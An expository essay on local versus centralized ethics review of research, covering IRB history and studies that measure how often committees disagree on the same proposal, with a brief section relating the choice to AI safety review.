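# Local versus centralized review of research and AI: consistency, expertise and local knowledge

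## What review committees do and why most of them are local

Research that could harm people, animals or the public usually needs a committee's approval before it can begin. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human participants. In local review, the IRB belongs to the institution where the work will take place, such as a university or hospital. This is the normal arrangement. The alternative is single review, in which one committee's decision covers every participating site. The difference matters most for a multisite study, which follows one plan at several institutions, because under local review each institution reaches its own decision about the same proposal.

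Not every IRB is local. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to speed up clinical trials, describes boards inside universities and health systems as well as independent boards, some of them run for profit. But academic researchers can rarely choose, because university policy typically requires them to use the university's own board, according to the think tank IFP. Britain's counterpart to the IRB is the research ethics committee (REC). British universities run their own RECs, while the National Health Service's RECs form a national system in which one committee's opinion covers all of a study's sites.

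### One proposal, from protocol to decision

Suppose a neurologist at a university hospital has a federal grant to test a new migraine drug against a placebo. She writes a protocol, the plan that sets out who may enrol, what will happen to them and how the team will watch for harm. She sends it to the hospital's IRB with the consent form that patients will sign. The IRB's review follows the Common Rule, regulations that 15 federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991 and that appear in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Because this is a drug trial, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also examine the protocol. This gives drug research a degree of national oversight that many other human experiments lack, as Edgar and Rothman pointed out in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond* (1995).

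The board has at least five members. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, at least one with something other than science, and at least one must have no tie to the hospital, either directly or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in the project can answer the board's questions but cannot otherwise take part in reviewing it. If nobody on the board knows enough about migraine drugs, the board may invite a specialist, who advises but does not vote. The Common Rule does not limit how many members may have ties to the hospital, and according to all the reports Edgar and Rothman had heard, these insiders dominate the discussion.

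Riskier studies get closer review, and some studies are exempt. If the neurologist only surveyed patients about their sleep, and recorded the answers so that nobody could readily trace them to a person, the regulations would not require a review. Even then, federal guidance recommends that someone other than the investigator confirm the exemption, as HHS explained in *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011).

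Expedited review covers studies on a published list of low-risk categories and minor changes to already approved studies. The chair, or one or more experienced members, can review these without a meeting. The study must involve no more than "minimal risk", which means harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

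The migraine trial goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and the study needs the votes of a majority of those present. To approve it, they have to find that:

- the design is sound and keeps the risks to participants to a minimum;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge;
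- the selection of participants is fair, with extra safeguards for people who are open to pressure, such as children and prisoners;
- participants will give informed consent, and the team will document it (the board can waive some of this);
- where appropriate, the team will monitor safety data and protect privacy.

Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighs harm to the people in a study but does not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings, including any harm to people outside the study.

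The board can approve the trial, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If it rejects the trial, it must give written reasons and let the neurologist respond. Hospital officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. After approval, the board reviews a trial like this one at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains, and it can suspend the work if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

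An IRB is often one of several review committees at the same institution. An animal care and use committee reviews work with live animals, judging whether the experiment justifies their suffering and whether the researchers have limited it. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and often work with dangerous organisms, including the risks to laboratory staff and the surrounding community. Both committees are local, like the IRB. Some clinical studies need more than one of these approvals. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare in Boston listed biosafety, radiation safety and conflict-of-interest reviews among the tasks that stay with each site even when a single IRB handles the ethics review.

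### Why the rules put review in the institution

Review committees existed before any general rule required them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set one up for its own clinical centre in 1953–54, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, and by the mid-1960s many other research organisations had followed. Scandals in the same period included one at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York, where in 1963 researchers injected poor elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent.

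In February 1966, William Stewart, the Surgeon General, announced that the Public Health Service would fund research on people only if the investigator's judgement was first reviewed by "a committee of his institutional associates". The committee had to consider the rights and welfare of the participants, the method of getting consent, and the risks and potential benefits. By July, the service had made each institution responsible for designing its own review system and had asked it for a general written assurance instead of a detailed one with every application (Stewart, 1966, *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*). In a clarification that December, the service explained that ethical problems differ from project to project, so someone has to look at the specifics of each one, and that it considered a group of colleagues at the institution the appropriate body to do so.

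Local review was also the easy option. A 1969 survey of 300 institutions, recounted by the National Academies, found that 70 percent of the committees were older than the 1966 requirement and that 34 percent had never modified or rejected a project. Edgar and Rothman read the choice of local review as partly defensive. NIH officials feared that Congress would cut research funding after the scandals, and review by colleagues was the least intrusive way to calm the public. The choice also assumed that research money was plentiful, so delays did little harm; that scientists cared about their institution's reputation and would not let shoddy work through; and that patients were wary of experiments, so a clear consent form would let them protect themselves. By 1995 Edgar and Rothman thought that all of these assumptions had weakened. They still wanted to keep review inside the institution, with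 more outsiders on the boards, partly because a nurse who sees something going wrong can report it down the corridor.

In 1973, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a National Human Experimentation Board to regulate all federally funded research on people. The proposal came amid anger over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had followed several hundred Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Kennedy's proposal did not win enough support, and Congress instead passed the National Research Act of 1974, which endorsed the local committees and created a National Commission to study them.

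The Commission favored local review. Its report, published in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), argued that local committees have "greater familiarity with the actual conditions surrounding the conduct of research" than a regional or national body would, and that they could work closely with investigators and teach their colleagues about research ethics. This is still the central argument for local review, and it is plausible, but the Commission did not test it. It surveyed IRB members, researchers and participants at 61 institutions, and a survey of local boards cannot show how a national one would have performed. The survey also found that when boards demanded changes to the consent procedure, the changes were nearly always to the form, and the revised forms were no more complete or easier to read than the others. *Report on the National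 Commission*, a critical article, called the endorsement predictable because researchers dominated the Commission and could take it for granted that boards full of researchers would protect participants well enough.

### One protocol, dozens of boards

This system took shape when a study generally took place at a single site, according to HHS in 2011, so each study had one board. Large trials came to have many boards, though nobody had decided that a protocol should have many reviewers. An interviewee in CenterWatch's *Proposed Common Rule updates focus on consent, definitions, streamlined IRB review* described a typical American study of perhaps 150 sites. A central board covers the half that have no IRB, and the other 75 each use their own, which makes 76 boards for one protocol. Running a trial in several countries also adds boards. Thomas Coates of the University of California, Los Angeles,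 told the National Academies workshop about a ten-year HIV prevention trial that had involved 14 IRBs in six countries.

HHS doubted that 76 boards catch more problems than one. *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM*, a summary of its 2011 proposals, found very little evidence that repeated review protects participants better, and suggested that it might protect them worse by spreading responsibility too thinly. The suggestion is conjecture, and the lack of evidence means less than it seems to, because HHS also acknowledged concern that the system was poorly set up to collect data on whether review works at all. Federal rules now require a single IRB for the American part of most federally funded multisite studies. HHS wrote in 2026 that in trials without federal money, dozens of sites may still separately review an identical document. The FDA is considering a rule to end this.

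### Consistency, accuracy and legitimacy

People who argue about local and single review often mix up complaints about consistency, accuracy and legitimacy. Boards are inconsistent when they contradict each other, and inaccurate when they approve bad studies or obstruct good ones. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept it, given who made it and how.

Suppose the neurologist adds a second hospital to her migraine trial. Both boards read the same protocol, which states that the drug is safe to take with other common medicines. In fact, the drug slows the breakdown of a widely used blood thinner, and patients who take both may bleed. Neither board has a member who would know this, so both approve the trial, and their decisions are consistent but wrong.

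Disagreement among boards is more informative about accuracy than agreement is. If ten boards split six to four over whether to approve a study, and there is a right answer, at least four of them are wrong. If all ten agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. So a high rate of disagreement is evidence of mistakes (or of questions on which reasonable boards may differ), but a low rate isn't evidence of accuracy. Single review makes decisions consistent across sites because only one board decides, so this consistency isn't evidence that the decisions are better. In the migraine case, single review would help only if the board happened to include, or thought to consult, someone who knew about blood thinners.

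Consistency gets most of the attention partly because it is easy to measure by sending many boards the same protocol and comparing their answers. Accuracy is harder to measure because serious harm is rare, and when a board refuses a study, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. The clearest evidence comes from disasters. Between 1956 and 1972, researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and parents had to agree to the study to get a child into the only part of the school with room. An ethics committee had reviewed the study, according to the National Academies, and the Tuskegee study had apparently gone through some review as well, but both continued until the press reported on them.

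A decision can also lack legitimacy even when it is consistent and correct. In the 1990s the IRB at George Washington University approved experiments that might have laid the groundwork for human cloning. (The researchers had already done them, and the board penalised them when it found out.) Edgar and Rothman asked who had given one university the job of deciding whether anyone should use human material in this way. They did not argue that the board had misjudged the risks, and their question would remain even if other boards had agreed with the approval. It also applies to the ordinary work of IRBs, since the institution picks the members, federal rules barely constrain its choice, and the members must keep working with colleagues whose studies they turn down. A central committee would raise the same question, because somebody has to appoint it too.

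### The same choice for AI

The companies that build the most advanced AI models do most of the safety review themselves, while shared bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some of the models. A developer knows its own model better than any outsider does, but it also has more to gain from releasing it. In AI, the choice between local and single review is about how much of the judgement should stay with the developer and how much should go to a body that sees many developers' models.

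## How often committees disagree about the same proposal

Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from research teams that took a multisite study through local review and then compared how the boards handled it. These reports are biased because researchers rarely write papers about boards that gave them no trouble. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, noted that most such British reports came from the investigators themselves, usually after a frustrating experience. A few studies avoid this bias by sending proposals to several committees as a test.

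### A low-risk survey at 43 clinics

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an attempt to run one low-risk survey study at 43 clinics for US veterans. Review boards exempted the study at one clinic, gave it expedited review at 10, required full review at 31 and rejected it at one. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, depending on the clinic.

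Federal regulations define these categories, so the boards mostly disagreed about how to apply a written rule to a harmless survey. One board reviewed the study twice, for two different clinics, and reached different decisions, which was inconsistent unless the clinics differed in a way that mattered to a survey.

Some boards also demanded changes that raised the risk to participants. A board could do this by, for example, requiring signed consent forms for a survey that could otherwise have been anonymous, which puts participants' names on file. Changes like these are better evidence of error than the split between expedited and full review, which might only reflect different degrees of caution.

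### Twelve British committees and a trial in premature babies

The best-designed test used the National Health Service's research ethics committees in Britain, where normally only one committee reviews each study. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 committees whose members did not know that anyone else was reviewing it. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the committees, helped to arrange this. Four committee coordinators recognised the application as a duplicate, and the HRA asked them to keep this secret.

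The application described a real trial the team was planning, with about 4,500 premature babies. These babies often need blood transfusions, and doctors disagree about whether to stop their milk feeds during a transfusion. Some fear that feeding raises the risk of a serious gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it, while others think stopping is more dangerous. Both practices are common, and the trial would assign babies to one or the other at random.

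The team built in four features to make the trial cheaper and faster:

- it would take all its data from existing electronic records;
- the information sheet for parents would be only two pages long;
- the sheet would suggest that babies might be safer inside the trial than outside it;
- consent would be "opt-out", so that staff would enrol a baby unless the parents objected.

A researcher attended six of the committee meetings and was available by telephone for the other six. The team gave all the committees standardised written answers and accepted most of the changes they asked for, but it refused to give up any of the four features.

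Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, all because of the opt-out consent. One called it "recruitment without consent". Another said the researchers should ask parents, since they had an opportunity to do so. The third accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, but did not explain why it was not justified in this one.

The researchers caused some of these rejections by refusing to compromise. Two of the three committees that rejected the study had asked for opt-in consent instead, and a team that only wanted to start its trial would probably have agreed. Eleven of the 12 committees would then probably have approved the study, with one rejecting it outright, but the consent process parents faced would have depended on which committee reviewed it. The committees disagreed either way, but the 9–3 split makes the disagreement look more like one about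 whether the trial should happen at all.

Six of the 12 committees had a paediatric "flag", meaning that they had specific expertise in reviewing research on children. Five of these six approved the trial, compared with four of the six others. If the three rejections had fallen at random, the flagged committees would have made at most one of them half the time. The flagged committees also seemed more relaxed about opt-out consent, with three raising no concern about it, compared with one of the others. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a quarter of the time. Twelve committees are far too few to show whether expertise in children's research makes committees more consistent or more permissive.

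### The Health Research Authority's own exercises

The HRA also tests its committees through a programme called Shared Ethical Debate. With the researchers' permission, it sends around 20 committees a real application that has already been reviewed, then compares the minutes of their meetings. The committees know that it is an exercise and cannot ask the researchers questions. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the 19th and 20th of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*.

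Exercise 19 was a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information before deciding, and six gave an unfavourable one. Exercise 20 was a small study of "safer sleep boxes", in which a newborn can sleep in the parents' bed. Fifteen of the 20 committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. Those five either had concerns about the box's safety or objected to including vulnerable young mothers, whom some other committees considered necessary to the research.

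In exercise 19, Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why six committees chose an unfavourable opinion over a provisional one. Committees with similar minutes reached different verdicts. A researcher who received an unfavourable opinion would have had trouble working out what to fix.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

These results are hard to compare directly because the studies had different numbers of committees and different verdicts. One way to compare them is by pairwise disagreement, the chance that two committees picked at random from a study reached different decisions on the same proposal.

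The 12 committees that reviewed the neonatal trial form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, so in 27 pairs (9 × 3) one committee approved and the other rejected. Pairwise disagreement is therefore 27 ÷ 66, or 41 percent.

With four possible decisions, as in the veterans' study, it is quicker to count the pairs that agree. The 10 expedited reviews make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 agreeing pairs, and the 31 full reviews make 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465. The one exemption and the one rejection match nothing. That gives 510 agreeing pairs out of 43 × 42 ÷ 2 = 903, which leaves 393 that disagree, or 44 percent. (Strictly, these are pairs of decisions, since one board decided twice.)

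The last column of the table counts the committees outside the largest group, which must all have been wrong if the proposal had one right answer.

| Study | Decisions | Pairs that disagree | Pairwise disagreement | Fewest wrong decisions, if one answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, veterans' survey | 1 exempt, 10 expedited, 31 full review, 1 rejected | 393 of 903 | 44% | 12 of 43 |
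| Gale and colleagues, neonatal trial | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 27 of 66 | 41% | 3 of 12 |
| Trace and Kolstoe, exercise 19 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 54 of 105 | 51% | 6 of 15 |
| Trace and Kolstoe, exercise 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 75 of 190 | 39% | 5 of 20 |

The percentages measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that committees disagree about 40 or 50 percent of the time.

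The disagreement in the veterans' figure is mostly about how closely to review the study, rather than whether to allow it. If we group the 42 decisions that did not reject the survey, only 42 of the 903 pairs of decisions disagree, which is under 5 percent. The other 351 disagreements would still have mattered to the researchers, because approval could take anywhere from two months to two years, but the survey's participants had less reason to care about them.

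Measured disagreement also depends on when decisions are recorded. The HRA exercises recorded the committees' first reactions, while the neonatal figure comes from final decisions after an exchange of letters. At the first stage, one of the 12 neonatal committees rejected the trial and the other 11 asked for written responses. Pairwise disagreement at that point would have been 11 of 66, or 17 percent. It rose to 41 percent because two more committees rejected the trial when the researchers would not give way. In the HRA exercises, discussion might have reduced disagreement. Many committees worried about the safety and purity of the herbal medicine, for example, and Trace and Kolstoe thought that speaking to the researchers might have reassured them.

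The number of available verdicts also limits how high pairwise disagreement can go. With two verdicts, it cannot rise much above half. Fifteen committees split as evenly as possible, eight to seven, produce 56 disagreeing pairs out of 105, and exercise 19 came close to that maximum with 54, or 51 percent. With four verdicts spread evenly over 43 decisions, 77 percent of pairs would disagree, so the veterans' 44 percent is much further below its maximum than exercise 19's 51 percent.

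The samples are also small. Pairwise disagreement about the neonatal trial would have been 30 percent if one more committee had approved it and 48 percent if one more had rejected it.

### How much agreement comes from chance

Two committees can agree on a proposal even if neither has read it carefully. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, described a Swedish study in which animal ethics committees approved the great majority of applications, about 18 percent of them only after changes. If two such committees each chose verdicts at random, giving plain approval 82 percent of the time and approval with changes 18 percent of the time, they would agree on about 70 percent of proposals (0.82² + 0.18²).

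Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that researchers observed with the agreement they would expect if the committees gave out verdicts in the same proportions but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Cohen's original version is for two judges, but a closely related statistic works for three or more.

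In 2004 and 2005, Angell and colleagues gave the same 18 real applications, of different types, to three committees in the English Midlands. For each application, one committee's decision counted, and the other two received it as an unmarked "dummy" among their usual business, though members might sometimes have guessed which applications were dummies. The three committees made the same decision on 11 applications and differed on seven, including one on which each committee decided differently.

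Angell and colleagues published all 54 decisions, so readers can follow the calculation. They counted the single favourable opinion as provisional, which gives 43 provisional decisions, nine unfavourable decisions and two rulings that the application was outside the committee's remit. Each application gives three pairs of committees, making 54 pairs in total, of which 41 agree. Observed agreement is therefore 41 ÷ 54, or 0.759. Expected agreement is (43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)², or 0.663. Kappa is then (0.759 − 0.663) ÷ (1 − 0.663), or about 0.285 (the paper gives 0.286).

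The committees agreed on 76 percent of pairs, but they would have agreed on 66 percent by chance alone. Angell and colleagues called the agreement "slight". They had only 18 applications, so they could not measure it precisely. Their 95 percent confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06, which would be no better than chance, to 0.73, which would be fairly good. Also, when one verdict is much more common than the others, as it was here, expected agreement is so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa substantially.

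In this study, two committees reviewing the same application disagreed 24 percent of the time, well below the figures in the table. I expect most of the gap comes from the choice of proposals. Angell and colleagues picked a range of applications, whereas the neonatal trial contained features that the researchers expected to be controversial, and doctors already disagree about herbal medicine. For an ordinary proposal, 24 percent is probably the better guide, though it comes from three committees in one region.

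Kappa isn't useful when there is only one proposal. If 12 committees each rejected a quarter of all proposals at random, they would split exactly 9–3 on a given proposal about a quarter of the time. Committees that agreed about nearly everything except opt-out consent could also split 9–3 on the neonatal trial. We can't distinguish these cases from the vote alone, but the written reasons help, because committees that rejected proposals at random would be unlikely to give the same objection. To learn whether committees can tell good proposals from bad ones, researchers need to give them many proposals.

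In the largest study comparing committees' decisions on the same proposals, *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) recruited a random sample of 50 American committees that review animal experiments. Each committee submitted the three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed most recently, and a second committee independently reviewed each of the 150 protocols. The committees could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until they had more information, or reject it.

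The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated, and most of the proposals that one committee disapproved were approved by the other. According to *Reports and comments*, a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*, agreement was no better than chance even for the protocols with the most severe procedures.

The second committees tended to be harsher than the first. This lowers the rate of matching verdicts, but it doesn't explain well why the verdicts showed no relationship. If the second committees had simply been one step stricter on every protocol, the protocols that worried the first committees most should still have worried the second ones most. Plous and Herzog also concluded that this bias did not fully account for their result. A more serious concern is that committees approve most protocols. If the first committees had turned down only a few of the 150, the second committees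 would have had little variation to match, and the study could have missed a modest relationship.

Varga reports that the reviewers in this study disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain the animals would feel, the only aspect with detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier study, by Dresser in 1989, which gave four hypothetical protocols to 32 American animal committees. The committees generally agreed that the experiments needed refining to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

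The reviewers also judged 61 percent of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Another committee had recently reviewed each of these protocols. Either committees were receiving many weak protocols and approving some of them, or they judge strangers' work much more harshly than their colleagues'.

### Agreeing to approve but not on what to change

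Committees that reach the same verdict can still ask for very different changes. Trace and Kolstoe, summarising earlier research, wrote that committees are relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. Several other studies fit this pattern, though the even split in exercise 19 does not. Outright rejection is uncommon, so the changes a committee demands matter more to most researchers than its verdict.

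*Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard Protocol for a Multicenter Clinical Trial* (Stair, Reed and colleagues, 2001) reports how 44 American boards responded to the same protocol. All of them eventually approved it, but their initial responses varied widely, and nearly all demanded changes to the consent form.

The neonatal trial drew similar demands. Ten of the 12 committees objected to the sentence suggesting that babies might be safer inside the trial, but they proposed different changes. Most wanted the sentence deleted, one called it potentially coercive, another called it disingenuous, and one wanted the sheet not to mention benefits. The committees that went on to approve the trial accepted the researchers' milder sentence, that taking part in research "may confer non-specific benefits".

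Other demands conflicted. One committee wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten to follow the standard guidance so that it would cover everything, while another found it rather long and asked for a shorter one. One committee insisted that parents sign something whether they opted in or out, but another warned that asking parents to sign a form to opt out might pressure them. Under local review at many hospitals, a trial team would have to satisfy all of these committees, which it could do only by using different documents at different sites.

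*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared what 16 boards had approved for the same trial, which tested two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. One board waived the requirement for consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the trial to enrol prisoners. Of the 120 possible pairs of boards, 15 (13 percent) disagreed on waiving consent, 55 (46 percent) on telephone consent and 39 (33 percent) on enrolling prisoners.

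Silverman and colleagues also checked the 16 approved consent forms for the basic elements that federal regulations say a form should contain, such as a description of the risks. Only three forms had them all. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The reading level required ranged from about eighth grade to that of someone who had finished secondary school. Checking the forms against the regulations is more useful than counting disagreements, because it compares the boards with a written standard as well as with one another.

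However, this study could not have shown disagreement about whether to approve the trial, because all 16 boards belonged to participating hospitals. A hospital whose board had refused would not have been in the sample.

Trace and Kolstoe tried to measure how much committees disagreed about content. They sorted every comment in the minutes into themes, such as data protection or the use of shopping vouchers as an incentive, and called a theme a "top theme" if at least about half of the committees had raised it. A committee's consistency score is the proportion of the themes it raised that were top themes. The score ranges from 0, if the committee raised no top themes, to 1, if it raised only top themes.

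The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes. Trace and Kolstoe also applied the method to the minutes of the neonatal trial, where the average was 0.32. Across all three exercises, only one committee scored above 0.5, with 0.60. So a typical committee mostly raised points that most other committees did not. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 different themes, but only 24 of these came up in more than a third of the committees. Each committee raised between nine and 37 themes.

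The score has some serious weaknesses:

- It counts topics and ignores opinions. If one committee praised a study's data protection and another condemned it, the score would treat them as consistent.
- Long lists push it down. The herbal medicine trial had eight top themes, so a committee that raised all eight and 27 others would score only 0.23. Trace and Kolstoe say that using a ratio corrects for the number of themes, but it does so only in part.
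- It gives a typing error the same weight as a danger to patients.
- It depends on the minutes, whose quality varied, and on how finely the analysts divided the comments into themes.
- It penalises a committee for noticing something that the others missed. In the migraine example, a board that alone spotted the interaction with blood thinners would lower its score by pointing it out.

The last of these is the most important, because it means a higher score is not always better. Trace and Kolstoe recommend using the score to compare committees within one exercise, since a contentious study lowers every committee's score. A very low score might be a reason to look at a committee more closely, but it would not show that the committee was doing badly.

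*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), a follow-up to the study of 18 applications, compared the issues raised in all 54 letters that the three committees had written. Informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design and then the care and protection of participants. Community considerations came up least, even though local committees are supposed to contribute knowledge of the community.

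### How far to trust the numbers

None of these studies used a representative sample of committees reviewing a representative sample of proposals. For the neonatal trial, the HRA asked 88 committees to take part, and 61 declined without giving a reason. Gale and colleagues then chose 12 of the 27 volunteers, partly according to which meetings they could attend. Committees that feel confident about their work may be more willing to let someone test it, but nobody has checked. If they are, the true level of disagreement would be higher than these studies found.

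Mock reviews have a different problem. Trace and Kolstoe found that some committees seemed to overcompensate because they knew they were in an exercise, while others had curiously little to say, perhaps because they had real applications waiting. Both reactions would exaggerate the differences between committees. Secrecy solves this, but secret tests are rare, partly because they take up the time of volunteers who believe they are reviewing a real study. (US government investigators once sent boards an entirely fictitious protocol, but their aim was to see whether the boards would catch it.)

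The American evidence is also old. The Silverman, Stair and Plous studies date from 2001, and Green's from 2006. Since then, federal rules have moved most federally funded multisite studies to a single IRB, so there are fewer chances to see many boards review the same protocol. Gale and colleagues similarly thought that Britain's single-approval system largely hides inconsistency. Researchers there see one committee's decision and never learn what the others would have decided. So if complaints about disagreement fall after a country adopts single review, its committees may still disagree.

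Newer studies have mostly examined other questions. Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025), in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, searched for empirical studies published between December 2012 and June 2024 and found 12. These included surveys of members, interviews and transcripts of meetings, but none repeated Plous and Herzog's test of giving the same protocols to two committees. Milford and colleagues rely on the older research when they say that reliability between committees is poor. For human research, *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports a survey in which only 21 percent of researchers and 31 percent of committee members wanted to keep separate review at every site. The survey shows dissatisfaction with separate review, but it did not measure how often Indian committees disagree.

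*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, published in 2015, found that 61 of the papers it analysed, or 31 percent, looked at variation between committees, while only 26 compared committees' performance with existing standards or laws. The biggest gap is the lack of evidence on whether review protects the people who take part in research, which no study had measured according to *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011). Without that evidence, it is impossible to say how much harm the disagreement does, or whether the stricter committees in any of these studies were the better ones.

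Research on animal committees has the same gap. Varga found 19 empirical studies of how these committees perform, and the few that looked at outcomes counted approvals or asked whether researchers complied with decisions. Varga suggested measuring how much the animals suffer. European law already requires researchers to classify the expected severity of each procedure and to report afterwards what each animal experienced, so some of the data should exist. For human trials, the nearest equivalent would be to compare participants' injuries under stricter and more lenient committees, but serious injuries are rare enough that such a study would have to be very large.

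## Why committees disagree and when that is a fault

Robertson, a law professor writing in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, knew of no research that found the root cause of disagreement between boards. Five years later, Trace and Kolstoe called for studies of why boards disagree. There is decent evidence for several causes, but not for how much each one contributes.

### What "minimal risk" means to 188 chairs

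American rules on research with children depend heavily on the size of the risk. If a study offers the children no direct benefit, a board can approve it only if the risk is minimal or, under extra conditions, a "minor increase over minimal risk". The regulations define minimal risk by comparison with daily life and routine examinations, but they do not define a minor increase.

In 2002, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of boards that reviewed research on children and asked them to classify procedures that researchers might perform on healthy 11-year-olds (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, 2004). The last column of the table gives pairwise disagreement, the chance that two chairs who answered would differ on whether the risk was low enough to approve.

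| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 152 | 32 | 2 | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 90 | 66 | 17 | 18% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 6 | 23 | 154 | 27% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 83 | 55 | 36 | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 43 | 81 | 51 | 42% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 13 | 56 | 111 | 48% |
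| Electromyography (a test of muscle activity) | 17 | 83 | 77 | 49% |

The drug study is the most revealing case because the question stated the risk. The chairs heard that a single dose of an antibiotic had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the child and no other adverse effects. According to Shah and colleagues, a child faces about the same risk of dying on one car trip across town in rush hour, which is part of ordinary life. Yet 59 percent of the chairs put the study in the highest category. They may not have known how dangerous cars are, or they may have thought that a risk parents accept for their own reasons is a poor guide to what a researcher may impose.

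Chairs still disagreed despite having a written definition. Sixty-two percent said they relied on it "a great deal", and they were more likely than those who hardly used it to rate some procedures, including the blood draw, as riskier. Chairs also differed over what counts as a benefit. Sixty percent counted extra psychological counselling that the research did not require, and 10 percent counted payment, although federal guidance says that boards should not.

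Chairs answered the survey by telephone, without their colleagues, so it measures how differently individuals read the rule. Full boards might differ less, since members can correct one another.

Other terms are also ambiguous. Klitzman's *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks* found that boards vary in whether they consider social risks, such as harm to a group's reputation, and in how much weight they give them. New rules can add ambiguities. The revised Common Rule requires consent forms to begin with "key information", and in 2021 the accrediting body AAHRPP reported wide variation in how boards were meeting that requirement.

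### Boards follow their own past decisions

The sociologist Laura Stark observed hours of board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2011). She told Inside Higher Ed that boards apply the same rules differently because members think about new cases in terms of those they have already decided, which she calls "local precedents".

Suppose a patient who had fasted for a blood test fainted during a study that the neurologist's board approved some years ago. The board has since required a nurse and a snack for every fasting study. A board across town has never had a patient faint and requires neither. Each board is consistent with its own past decisions, so each can reasonably believe it is careful and fair, even as their requirements diverge. Courts face the same problem, but they publish their rulings and a higher court can reconcile them, whereas boards rarely see one another's decisions.

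For years, review boards had approved Robertson's practice of telling participants in advance how much they would be paid. After Robertson moved to the University of Arizona, the board there considered it "undue influence". On another policy question, Robertson found that some universities forbade what others required, though almost nobody writing about research ethics defended either extreme.

When a study is of a new kind, boards have no precedent to follow. Each board has to work out its own answer, which may well guide its later decisions.

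Boards can also be reluctant to adopt another board's solution. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. One administrator expected that if she called another board to explain how hers had resolved an issue, its members would thank her and then work it out for themselves, because "we don't like other people telling us how to run our own shop".

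### Fear of audits and lawsuits

Some boards in Klitzman's interviews had become more cautious, or "obsessive", after federal audits or research shutdowns at their institutions, or out of fear of them. Interviewees spoke of a "Reign of Terror". *Regulating Human Research*, a book on the growth of the review system, describes the wider reaction as "hypercompliance". The rules for social research had not changed, but institutions read them more strictly and began to bring unfunded and exempt projects under review. So institutions with different histories could apply the same rule with very different degrees of caution.

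Lawsuits are a weaker explanation. A single lawyer was behind many of the suits filed over clinical trials in a flurry in the early 2000s, some of which targeted boards and individual members. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), an article on secrecy in research review, notes that the expected wave of suits never came and that they remain fairly rare. Boards may still fear them, and that caution may be one reason they are rare. Comparing decisions at audited and unaudited institutions would test the effect of fear better than interviews can.

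### Who is in the room

Klitzman's interviewees described some boards as "nitpicky" and others as "user-friendly" or "pro-research". They traced the difference largely to the chair and a few vocal members, and to whether those people did research themselves. One interviewee complained about a city-wide board made up mostly of laypeople, some of whom brought four pages of handwritten notes on a very small study.

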